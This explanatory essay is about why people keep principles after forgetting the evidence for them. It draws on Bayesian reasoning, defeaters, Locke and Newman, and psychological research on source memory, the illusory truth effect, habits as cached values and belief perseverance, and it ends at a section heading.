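# Why principles are hard to revise once their original evidence is forgotten

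## What does it mean to hold a principle whose evidence is forgotten?

People keep many of their beliefs long after they have forgotten the reasons for them. Someone may be sure that a certain road floods in winter, or that one should never lend money to relatives, without remembering why they first came to believe it. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of forgotten evidence. It matters most for principles, meaning general beliefs about what is true or what one should do that settle many particular cases, because a mistaken principle leads to the same error wherever it applies. When the evidence for a principle has been forgotten, the mistake is also hard to correct, because correcting it properly often requires knowing what the principle was based on.

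Holding a principle after forgetting its evidence is a topic in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, though psychologists and computer scientists have worked on it too. John Locke described the situation at the end of the seventeenth century, and John Henry Newman disagreed with him in 1870.

### A physician's rule

A physician will not give drug D to older patients, because she believes it does them more harm than good. She started with no opinion either way. Then she read a clinical trial in which older patients on D did badly, and a senior teacher told her he had seen the same thing on his wards. The trial and the teacher's experience are her grounds for the belief, meaning the evidence that led her to adopt it.

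Her credence is how confident she is in the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her confidence can also be expressed as odds, which are her credence that the claim is true divided by her credence that it is false. If she has no idea either way, her credence is 0.5 and her odds are 1 to 1.

How far a piece of evidence should move her depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a trial like hers would turn out badly 40% of the time if D does harm older patients, and 5% of the time if it does not. The ratio is then 8. The teacher's experience is weaker evidence, since a run of bad cases on a ward can easily happen by chance, and its ratio is 2. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence, is simple when written in odds:

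odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The trial raises her odds from 1:1 to 8:1, and the teacher's word raises them to 16:1, which is a credence of 16/17, or about 94%. She can multiply the two ratios only because the grounds are independent, meaning that, given the truth about D, the trial's result makes the teacher's experience neither more nor less likely. If the teacher had formed his view by reading the trial, his word would have added nothing, and she should have stopped at 8:1.

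Ten years later she remembers neither the trial nor the teacher. She is still about 94% sure.

The physician remembers her odds of 16 to 1 but not the starting odds and evidence that produced them. They could have come from one very strong trial, from four weak observations with a ratio of 2 each, or from starting out at 16 to 1 and never seeing any evidence. The loss does no harm until something new comes along. Suppose a colleague mentions a trial in which older patients did badly on D. If it is a new and equally good trial, her odds should go up to 128 to 1. If it is the one she read ten years ago, they should stay at 16 to 1, and she has no way of telling which trial it is.

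### Evidence against the rule, and evidence against its grounds

In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a reason for believing something. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. His example is an object that looks red, which is ordinarily a good reason to think that it is red. Someone who then learns that red lamps are shining on it, and that such lamps can make things that are not red look red, no longer has that reason. But the lamps are no evidence that the object is some other colour, and it may well be red.

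The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to Roderick Chisholm, who used the same red-light case to argue that appearances give good but defeasible reasons for beliefs about the world. It also notes that some later theories add a category, undermining, for discoveries that a premise was false. For the physician, it makes little difference whether somebody invented the trial's data or the data were real but misleading. The trial stops counting as evidence in either case, so "undercutting" covers both here.

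Suppose she meets rebutting evidence against her rule: a new, independent study in which older patients did well on D, a result four times as probable if the rule is wrong as if it is right. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so her odds fall from 16:1 to 4:1 and her credence falls to 80%. She can calculate this without remembering anything about her original grounds, as long as she knows that the study is new to her.

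Undercutting evidence works differently. Suppose it emerges that the staff in the original trial gave the older patients a double dose by mistake. Those patients would then have done badly whether or not the normal dose is harmful, so the trial's likelihood ratio was really 1. She must therefore divide her odds by 8, which leaves 2 to 1, or about 67%. This is where the teacher's word alone would have put her. Her odds fall no lower because a botched trial is not evidence that D is safe. But she can make this correction only if she knows that her odds include a factor of 8 from the trial.

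Scott Sturgeon has argued that undercutting evidence counts against a belief only in combination with a further belief about what the first one rests on, whereas rebutting evidence needs no such help. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this claim and defends Pollock's account. Suppose a physician has no idea that her rule came from the trial with the dosing error. News of the error does not count against her rule if Sturgeon is right and may count against it if Casullo is, but she will not make the correction in either case.

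### Forgotten, discredited and missing grounds

If the physician has merely forgotten her evidence, the evidence itself hasn't changed. The trial was sound, the teacher saw what he said he saw, and 16 to 1 is still the right summary of everything she has learned about D, although she can't explain how she reached it.

Forgetting evidence is different from learning that it has been discredited. Anyone who relied on the trial and learns of the dosing error should be less than 94% confident, even if they remember the trial perfectly. Psychologists use the term belief perseverance for continuing to believe something after its evidence has been openly discredited, which requires no forgetting. The two problems can occur together. If a journal retracted the trial in the ninth year, the physician would read the notice without realizing that it undermined the belief.

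Other beliefs never had grounds. She might have trained on a ward where nobody gave D to older patients, picked up the habit and never asked why. In *Notional and Real Assent*, a chapter of his *Grammar of Assent*, Newman gives the everyday example of a man who calls himself a Tory or a Liberal because he grew up as one.

The border is not perfectly sharp, because the settled practice of a ward full of competent doctors is itself some evidence. How much evidence it provides depends on where the doctors learned it. Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* cites a rule of English law that a court will accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of a copy, and extends the rule to hearsay in general. A claim that began with one witness is at most as reliable as that witness, however many people repeat it, and each retelling weakens it. So if all forty doctors on the ward learned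 the rule from the same teacher, the physician has one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2 at best. Locke complained that people commonly do the opposite and give an opinion more authority as it ages.

Any of these histories can leave a doctor confident in a rule but unable to say why when a student asks.

### Locke: relying on having once judged well

Locke holds as a general principle that the strength of a person's assent should match the strength of the evidence. At the start of his chapter on the degrees of assent, he acknowledges that forgetting makes this difficult, since even people with excellent memories can hardly ever retain all the proofs that once persuaded them. He thinks it is enough that they once examined the matter carefully and fairly, reached a conclusion on the whole evidence, and remembered that conclusion. From then on they rely on what he calls "the testimony of their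 memories" that the opinion deserved a certain degree of assent.

He defends this by arguing that the alternatives are impossible. Nobody could keep every proof in mind, in order, when the proofs on a single question can fill a large volume, or re-examine the evidence for every opinion every day. People who refused to rely on past judgments would either believe almost nothing or change their minds constantly, giving in to whoever had studied the question most recently and had arguments they could not answer on the spot. That last point is a good one, because a physician who has forgotten her reasons will lose most arguments with a well-prepared salesman for D, and those losses are weak evidence about the drug.

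On this account, the physician's 94% is a record of a past examination, and it is worth only as much as that examination. Locke writes that sticking to past judgments is often the cause of great obstinacy in error, but he blames the careless original judgment, not the reliance on memory. Many people, he says, suppose that they have judged a matter rightly only because they have never thought otherwise, when in fact "they never judged at all". He adds that these people generally hold their opinions most fiercely.

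He offers that last remark as common observation, without evidence, and it may not hold everywhere. But it exposes a weakness in his own account. His defence covers people who once examined the question carefully, and someone who never did may have the same impression of having done so. The physician cannot tell from her confidence whether she ever examined the question carefully.

Locke advises against expecting an opponent to drop an old opinion just because he cannot immediately answer an objection. Someone who examines before he believes needs time to go over the evidence again, "recalling what is out of his mind". If he took the opinion on trust, and time and custom have made it seem self-evident to him, a stranger's arguments are even less likely to change his mind. Locke concludes that people should be gentler with one another's stubbornness, since most are no better themselves.

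Leibniz agreed with nearly all of this in *New Essays*, his reply to Locke, but added that people should sometimes write a short note of their reasons for an important opinion, since they will often have to justify it later to themselves or to others. The physician would need only a single card reading "trial, 8; teacher, 2". Leibniz also drew a comparison with the courts, which do not normally reopen a verdict but will in some cases when new facts appear. He thought people should always be willing to reconsider judgments based on probability when weighty new reasons turn up, but should act firmly on the old judgment when there is no time left to deliberate.

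### Newman: assent that sustains itself

Newman, an English theologian who later became a cardinal, thought Locke had described how minds ought to work according to a theory, without looking at how they do work. His argument, in the chapter *Assent considered as Unconditional*, rests on a distinction between inference and assent. To infer is to accept a conclusion on the basis of premises, and the inference is stronger or weaker depending on them. To assent is to take something as true, without conditions. In Newman's view, assent also has no degrees, so a person either assents or does not.

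Newman argues that assent is distinct from inference, and he lists cases in which people have one without the other. In the first, people have forgotten the evidence for a belief but still hold it. Over a lifetime people collect many opinions, which he calls the clothing and furniture of the mind. They had some reason for adopting each one, perhaps another person's authority or something they read, but they have long since forgotten it. The beliefs are now "self-sustained in our minds" and are "in no sense conclusions". People can also stop believing something although the arguments for it seem as good as ever. A mathematician may check a long proof repeatedly and find no fault in it, yet withhold assent until colleagues have confirmed the result.

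Newman thought that a belief can remain after the reason for it has gone. He still doubted whether anyone ever assents without at least some substitute for a reason, and he said that nobody can rightly assent without sufficient grounds. In the chapter *Certitude* he adds that he has always taken for granted that Julius Caesar invaded Britain, and that he could find adequate reasons for it if he had to. No doubt he could, but they need not be the reasons that first persuaded him. Similarly, a physician who looks up a new justification for her rule has not recovered the old one.

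Locke and Newman both accept that people forget their evidence and go on believing, and neither thinks this is a fault in itself. They disagree about what remains once the evidence is forgotten. Locke thinks people keep a degree of confidence because they remember that the evidence once justified it, so the belief still depends indirectly on evidence. For Newman, what remains is a plain acceptance that no longer depends on any argument.

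In *Degrees of Assent*, a Gifford lecture, the philosopher H. H. Price mostly sided with Locke against Newman. He agreed with Newman that Locke was inconsistent to forbid more assurance than the evidence warrants and yet see nothing wrong in people treating near-certainties as certain. He also accepted Newman's observations of how people believe. But such observations cannot refute a rule about how people ought to believe unless they show that nobody could follow it. The dispute therefore depends on whether assent has degrees, and Price thought it plainly does. A person who is fairly confident of fine weather tomorrow will fill the car with petrol and look for the field glasses, while knowing that it may rain. Price suspected that the quarrel was partly verbal, with Locke measuring as confidence the same state of mind that Newman measured as doubt.

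Price seems right that belief comes in degrees, since the physician's 94% makes no sense otherwise. But Newman's observation about forgotten warrants doesn't depend on his winning that argument. A belief can have a degree that no longer depends on whatever originally fixed it. If the physician discovers that she never looked into the question and only absorbed the rule from her ward, then on Locke's account her confidence should drop immediately, because only the supposed memory of a careful judgment supported it. Newman would expect her to keep the rule, at least for a while. In *Complex Assent* he allows that first assents are "often little more than prejudices" and that objections have no direct force against them. When objections multiply, they count against the implicit reasoning behind the belief and gradually weaken the habit of holding it, until the belief is gone. The believer may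 not notice when this happens.

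## How does a belief come to stand without its reasons?

Newman observed that people keep opinions after they have forgotten the arguments for them, but he said little about the mechanism. Psychologists have since studied several processes that could cause this. People remember what they learned for longer than they remember where they learned it. A claim seems truer when they hear it again, even if the repetition adds no evidence. And someone who has acted on a judgment many times may keep doing so out of habit, without thinking about why they started.

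### Losing the source

Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia don't remember learning it. Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, or general knowledge, from episodic memory, or memory of particular personal experiences. People usually learn a fact during a particular episode, such as a lesson or a conversation. When they later use the fact in other settings, they practice recalling it but not the occasion on which they learned it, so years later they may remember only the fact.

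Psychologists call the way people judge where a memory came from source monitoring. On the usual account, memories carry no label naming their source, so people have to infer it. If a memory is full of sights and sounds, they infer that they probably witnessed the event. If it sounds like something a certain friend would say, they credit the friend. These inferences can be wrong even when the content of the memory is clear. The Debrief's *Truth Effect*, a news report on research into repetition and false memories, gives an example. Many people remember Hannibal Lecter saying "Hello Clarice" in *The Silence of the Lambs*, but he says "Good morning". Some may be remembering Jim Carrey, who says the line while imitating Lecter in *The Cable Guy*.

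Forgetting a source does more harm when the source was unreliable. Suppose someone with even odds on whether a food additive causes headaches reads a persuasive article claiming that it does, then learns that a rival manufacturer paid for the article. Taken at face value, the article would have a likelihood ratio of 4, but because she knows who paid for it, she gives it a ratio of 1 and her odds stay even. A year later she remembers the argument but not the sponsor, and her odds drift up to 4 to 1 although she has learned nothing new. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. The effect is fragile and appears in experiments mainly when people learn that a source is unreliable after taking in the message.

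The sleeper effect raises a difficulty for Locke's defence of relying on past judgments. He assumed that people retain their judgment of the evidence as a whole. The reader of the article correctly judged that it gave her no evidence for its claim, but she retained the claim without that judgment attached.

### Repetition

*That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on repetition and opinions, recounts a 1977 study in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge whether statements were true. Some were true and others were false, such as the claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The participants returned two and four weeks later to judge a mixture of old and new statements. They rated the repeated ones as more valid, whether or not they were true. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

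Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies published from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with null results were missing from the literature, and an earlier review had noted that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant result. After correcting for the missing studies, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would get a higher truth rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

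This effect is small and varied a good deal between studies. It was about as large for false statements as for true ones, but smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for the trivia that most experiments use. According to EBSCO's reference article *Illusory truth effect*, the second encounter with a statement adds the most to the effect and later ones add little, even in a study that repeated statements up to 27 times.

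The leading explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem true is fluency, the ease with which people take something in. A statement they have met before is easier to process, and they mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A rival explanation, which may be compatible with the first, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so the statement seems to fit better with what the person already knows. Outside the laboratory, familiarity is a fair guide to truth because people mostly try to say true things. But one report copied by forty people can make a claim as familiar as forty independent reports would, which encourages the mistake Locke complained of, in which an opinion gains authority merely by being repeated.

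The size of the effect seems to depend a lot on what people do when they first meet a claim. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 when participants had simply read or heard the statements, and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task with them, such as rating how interesting they were. When participants had first judged whether each statement was true, the effect was only 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. This supports Locke's advice to examine an opinion before adopting it. However, some of the individual studies suggest that the protection wears off after about two days, even allowing for how well participants remember the statements.

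Clear signs that a statement was false, given at the first exposure, reversed the effect on average (−0.18), and people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Information about the source's reliability often helped, but Ye and colleagues note that the benefit may depend on whether participants still recall it when they judge the statement. In the sleeper effect, people no longer recall this information when they make their judgment.

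Researchers disagree about how far knowledge protects people from believing repeated falsehoods. Fazio and colleagues earlier found that repetition raised belief even in statements that participants knew to be false, and proposed that people rely first on fluency, or how easily they process a statement. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compared that model with one in which people consult their knowledge first. The two models did about equally well on the existing data, but the knowledge-first model did better in new experiments with 324 participants.

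If that is right, repetition should influence people most where they know least. Experimenters usually pick statements that participants cannot check, and repetition does not reliably make wildly implausible statements seem truer. Even the longest delays in the meta-analysis are short compared with how long people hold principles. In studies that waited more than a week, the effect was 0.25, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.44. Repetition therefore poorly explains how someone comes to hold a principle against the evidence, but it better explains how an unexamined principle, heard at home or on a hospital ward, comes to feel like common knowledge.

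### Belief as a habit

In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce describes settling an opinion by picking any answer one likes, "constantly reiterating it", and turning away from whatever might disturb it. He calls this the method of tenacity and says that many people use it.

Peirce treats belief as a kind of habit that guides desires and shapes action, and as a calm state that people are content to stay in. Doubt, for him, is an uneasy state that they struggle to escape. He calls this struggle inquiry and thinks only the irritation of doubt starts it. People stop inquiring once they reach a firm belief, whether or not it is true: "as soon as a firm belief is reached we are entirely satisfied".

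On this view, there is nothing odd about holding a belief without remembering the reasons for it. People use reasons during inquiry, when they are trying to get rid of a doubt. Afterwards, the belief guides their actions as a habit, and they have no particular need to keep the reasons. Peirce insisted that only real doubt prompts inquiry, and that merely phrasing a belief as a question does not. So people won't look for their reasons merely because someone points out that they are missing.

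Peirce thought that tenacity, or clinging to an opinion, fails in practice because people live together. A tenacious person will meet others who think differently, and in a saner moment it will occur to him that their opinions are as good as his own. A state or a church can delay this by making everyone believe the same thing, but no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Believing whatever seems agreeable to reason also fails, in his view, because what seems agreeable changes with fashion. He preferred the method of science, which settles questions by something outside human opinion.

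In lecture notes on Peirce's essay, Hauptli (2014) points out a tension between Peirce's claim that the only object of inquiry is to settle opinion and his reason for recommending science, which is that people want their opinions to agree with the facts. If people wanted only settled opinions, a contented dogmatist would lack nothing. The essay is more convincing about why people stop inquiring than about what they want from inquiry. Its account of why they stop is worrying, because it implies that a principle that never runs into disagreement or failure may never be reviewed.

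### Cached values

Reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward, has a precise account of how a verdict can lose its reasons. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, describe two ways of choosing an action. A model-free learner keeps a single number for each action in each kind of situation, which summarises how well the action has turned out so far. This number is the cached value. After each attempt the learner adjusts it:

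new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the result was than expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, determines how far a single result moves the value.

Suppose an action has earned a reward of 10 for so long that its cached value is 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. Then the reward stops. After the first unrewarded attempt the value is 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9, and after the second it is 8.1. Each attempt removes a tenth of what is left, so after *n* attempts the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. It is still about 3.5 after 10 attempts and takes 22 to fall below 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 it would take only 4, but then one unlucky result would halve the cached value of a good action.

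The cached value is a weighted average of past rewards in which recent ones count for more. Nobody can recover the individual rewards from the average. A value of about 5 could come from an action that always yields 5 or from one that yields 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The physician who remembers only her odds of 16 to 1 can't recover her evidence either, but she knows which claim the odds are about. A cached value is attached to an action and contains no information about what the action leads to.

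A model-based learner stores a model of the world instead. It records which outcomes each action is likely to lead to and, separately, how much each outcome is currently worth. To evaluate an action, it multiplies the probability of each outcome by that outcome's current worth and adds up the results. If pressing a lever always delivers sweetened water worth 10, pressing is worth 10. If the water becomes worthless, the value of pressing falls to 0 before the learner presses the lever again. The learner can revise its evaluation this way because it still stores the reason for the action.

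Comparing every possible plan can take a lot of computation. With five options at each step, there are 15,625 possible six-step plans. Retrieving a stored value takes only one look-up, so it can make sense to store conclusions and discard the reasoning behind them.

Experiments on rats use the difference between the two to find out which kind of learning is in control. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure, which Adams and Dickinson developed. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then devalue the pellets, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. They return the rats to the lever but deliver no food, because a rat that received pellets could learn by trial and error that pressing no longer produces something it wants. Without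 pellets, the rat can respond to the change only if it connects the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their new value.

Rats moderately trained to press a lever for food press less once they no longer want the food, but rats trained extensively keep pressing. The usual interpretation is that pressing started as a way to get food and became a habit.

*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes two ideas of what such a habit consists of. The older one is a direct link between a stimulus and a response, with no value attached to either. The newer one is a cached value, which means the animal still chooses the action because it has been rewarded in the past. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) defend the older idea, arguing that settings, times of day and preceding actions trigger habits without any active goal. Both ideas explain why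 a rat keeps pressing a lever. A principle is more like a cached value, because a person who holds a principle thinks the action is good or bad and does not merely find herself doing it.

### Rules of avoidance

In the arithmetic above, the value fell because the learner kept trying the action. If the learner stops trying it, the value stops changing. A cached value that is too high therefore gets corrected, since the learner keeps choosing the action and getting less reward than the value predicted, but a value that is too low may never be corrected, because it can lead the learner to avoid the action.

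A restaurant serves a good meal, worth +5, four times out of five and a bad one, worth −10, the rest of the time, so a visit is worth +2 on average. A diner starts with an estimated value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and keeps going back as long as the estimate is not negative. If the first meal is bad, the estimate drops to −1 and the diner never returns. One good meal raises it to 0.5, but a bad second meal then lowers it to −0.55. After two good meals, a bad third still lowers it to about −0.15. Only a diner whose first three meals are all good will return after a bad fourth. The chance of three good meals in a row is 0.8³, or 51%, so almost half of all diners give up on a good restaurant within three visits and go on believing that it is bad.

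People who avoid something after a bad experience stop getting evidence that could change their minds. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. It can affect any learner, not only one who relies on cached values. A physician who never prescribes a drug to older patients never sees it help them, however carefully she reasons. But if she reasons from a model of the world, she can learn from other physicians' results. If she relies only on a cached value, she has to prescribe the drug herself to revise that value.

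Many principles are prohibitions, which makes the effect more serious than the restaurant example suggests. A person who never lends money to relatives gets no evidence about which of them would have paid it back. She may also count every year without a family quarrel over money as a success for the rule.

### Moral rules as cached values

The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett have each proposed that some moral judgments rest on cached values. Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) applies the idea to a well-known puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to drop a large man from a footbridge into its path. People are much less likely to approve of pushing him than of using a switch to open a trapdoor under him, though the outcome is the same.

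Crockett explains this by the two actions' different histories. From early childhood, pushing people has led to punishment and to the distress of the person pushed, so pushing has a strongly negative cached value. Flipping switches has no such history. A person who judges by cached values will therefore object to the push even in the rare case where it saves lives, much as an overtrained rat presses for food it doesn't want. Crockett thinks that planning and inborn reflexes also contribute to moral judgments, so cached values don't explain all rule-based morality. Reflexive recoil from a frightening outcome, for example, also counts against pushing. She also suggests that people can adjust cached values by imagining what an action would lead to, or by being told. If so, people can revise a moral prohibition without breaking it, and it need not persist the way a bad opinion of a restaurant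 does when one never goes back.

The proposal fits the finding that many people are distressed by carrying out pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at someone, even though they know it is harmless. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) tested it more directly in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. Their 36 participants made choices that could lead to electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. They first chose between two pictures, each of which usually led to one coloured zone but led to the other about 30% of the time. In either zone, a second choice ended in a shock or no shock. If a first choice led to its less likely zone and then to a shock, a model-based learner should repeat that choice because it normally leads to the other zone, whereas a model-free learner should switch because the choice ended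 in pain.

People used a mix of model-based and model-free learning. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), they averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. So they relied slightly more on cached values when the harm would fall on someone else. But they were learning about unfamiliar pictures over a few hours, which is very different from learning a prohibition in childhood.

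A larger set of experiments complicates the proposal. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 people a series of 13 realistic dilemmas over four experiments. In each dilemma, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders, a moral rule favoured one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, participants read about the outcome. For a randomly chosen half, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, and for the rest it was the reverse.

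Both groups learned from the outcomes of their choices. In the first experiment, the share of people making cost-benefit choices rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last when those choices turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% when following rules turned out well. The experience also affected general attitudes, leaving the two groups about half a standard deviation apart (d = 0.56) on a questionnaire about whether it is right to harm some people for the greater good. In the fourth experiment, participants who seemed to have learned about the two strategies in general, and not just about particular kinds of action, still showed the difference about two hours later, in what they took to be an unrelated study by other researchers.

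Effects on real donations were weaker. In the second experiment, people divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73. The third experiment, with twice as many participants, found no significant difference in donations overall but did find one among people who had learned about the strategies in general.

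Most of this learning looked model-based. Maier and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of learning to people's choices. In the second experiment, a model-based account of learning about strategies best described 79% of participants in the group where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded. In the other group, a different model-based account, of learning whether to act or refrain, best described 62%. Participants' aversion to harmless versions of violent acts, the standard sign of a cached value, did not differ between the groups. Maier and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because they did not design the experiments to separate the two kinds of learning. A model-free learner might also invent probabilities afterwards to match a gut feeling.

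On the evidence so far, people can quickly adjust how much they rely on moral rules by learning what the rules lead to. But thirteen stories in one sitting test new learning, so they don't rule out cached values, which are mainly meant to explain old learning, such as rules that people have followed since childhood.

Maier and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment whether they had used the outcomes to make their choices. Most of those who said yes appeared unaware of the pattern. One reported having worried less about outcomes because they were so unpredictable. These people had changed their moral outlook in response to evidence they could not have described minutes later.

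### Do people form habits as rats do?

The most serious difficulty for the habit explanation is that the basic result in rats has been very hard to reproduce in people. By 2018 only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In it, 31 participants pressed keys for snacks during either one or three days of training. De Wit and colleagues then reported five failed attempts to show the same effect.

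In one, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode from one wrist and tested whether the students still pressed to protect it. Those who had practised more were no more likely to do so. The last two attempts copied the snack experiment. In the second, people who trained for one day pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those who trained for three days pressed about 11,400 times. Both groups cut back equally on presses for the snack they had just eaten until full.

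Other laboratories have also struggled to show that more training strengthens habits. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* reports that five times as much training did not strengthen habits of avoidance. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* used another standard test and found no sign of habit after three days of training. In two further replications of the snack experiment, many people did keep pressing for the unwanted food, but as often after one day as after three. The researchers suggested that habits had formed within a day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) propose instead that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, replacing the snacks with money and making the devalued outcome a financial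 loss. Training length again made no difference, but far fewer people kept pressing, and those who did had often misunderstood the instructions.

Hardwick (2019) offered the best answer to these failures, proposing that people do form habits, but that slower, deliberate thinking usually replaces the habitual response before they make it. Twenty-two people practised matching four unfamiliar symbols to four keys, for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With unlimited time to answer, people learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one. But when they had to answer within roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds of seeing a symbol, the old responses came back. Over the first 300 milliseconds in which an accurate answer was possible, they gave the outdated answer 25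 percentage points more often after four days of practice than after minimal practice. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found a similar pattern in 2025. Overtraining biased responses made after half a second to a second, and the bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds.

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment out of the laboratory. Participants could open a game on their own phones whenever they wanted and dig for gold worth real money. Each visit cost a little gold. On one day the game showed that their warehouse was full, so further digging earned nothing. Visits then fell by an estimated 88% or so among people who had been playing for three days, and by 77% and 72% in two groups who had been playing for ten. The smaller drop after longer training is the effect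 that de Wit and colleagues had looked for. The result is not entirely secure, because a preplanned index of how far each person adapted showed no difference between short and long training.

People probably do form habits that no longer depend on reasons, but in the laboratory these habits mostly appear when people have no time to think, which limits how much the habits can explain. A physician deciding what to prescribe has minutes, and someone reconsidering a moral principle may have years. If a second or two of thought were always enough to overcome a habit, no principle would survive reflection merely because it was habitual.

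But the people in these experiments had the knowledge they needed to correct their responses. Hardwick's participants, for example, knew which keys had changed. Someone who has forgotten what a rule was for may have no basis for questioning it, even with plenty of time to think. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) offers weak evidence that this kind of forgetting matters. For six days, 29 people practised responding to four organisations, each of which led to some points and a picture of either a face or a landscape. Their responses were about 96% correct. On the first day they could say which organisation led to which kind of picture 93% of the time, but by the end this had fallen to 79%, although they had been seeing the pictures throughout. The experimenters reminded anyone who had made mistakes of the correct pairings, then devalued one kind of picture.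 People who had remembered less before the reminder tended to be worse at withholding responses that no longer served a purpose. The correlation was weak (r = −0.35) and reached statistical significance only after the researchers excluded two participants who had not followed the instructions.

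## Do people keep beliefs after the evidence has been withdrawn?

Evidence can be withdrawn as well as forgotten, as when a journal retracts a study or a witness admits to lying. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people who learn of a withdrawal give up the beliefs they had based on that evidence. Most often they give up part of the belief, though how much they keep varies widely between experiments.

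### False scores and invented firefighters

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with a total of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, but they had assigned the results at random in advance. They later admitted this in a debriefing, and the participants understood and accepted the explanation. Even so, those who had been told they did well continued to rate their ability more highly, and to expect better future scores, than those who had been told they did badly.

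In the second experiment, observers watched the whole session, including the debriefing, and they too kept their first impression of the participant's ability. Wounded or flattered pride therefore can't be the whole explanation, since the observers' own abilities were not in question. The participants' false opinions of themselves mostly disappeared when the experimenters also described, during the debriefing, how first impressions can outlast their evidence.

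Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, looked for the same effect in a general belief about the world. In their first experiment, most of the 70 Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw how each had answered five questions that offered a risky and a cautious choice. Half of these students read that the successful firefighter preferred risks, and the other half read that he preferred caution. The students then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found.

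Two thirds of the students then read in a detailed debriefing that the experimenters had invented key information about the firefighters, that other students had received the opposite pattern, and that nobody running the study knew the true relationship. Anderson and colleagues chose this procedure because it makes clear how far people ought to change their minds. Ordinary counter-evidence should move people somewhat, but observers can disagree about how much. When all the evidence for a belief turns out to be fictitious, people should return to what they believed before they saw it.

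The experimenters measured the students' beliefs by asking what percentage of risky choices good and bad firefighters would make on five new questions, then subtracting the figure for bad firefighters from the figure for good ones. A positive score means that the student expected good firefighters to take more risks. A control group that had read nothing about either firefighter's success averaged 19.4. Students who never received the debriefing averaged 41.8 if they had read about the successful risk-taker and −10.9 if they had read about the cautious success, a gap of 52.7 points. Students who did receive it averaged 31.7 and −5.5. The debriefing should have closed the gap, but 37.2 points, or about 70%, remained.

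Anderson and colleagues wrote that the beliefs had survived "virtually intact" because the drop was not statistically significant. But with only 10 or 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop, and they did find one in their second experiment.

The students understood the debriefing well enough to describe it accurately afterwards, and none said they suspected it was untrue. But they thought the relationship they had read about was correct, so it hardly mattered to them that the two cases were fictitious. Several were worried for the experimenters. One who had read about the successful risk-taker warned that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although other students in the same experiment believed it was negative.

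### Explanations that outlive their evidence

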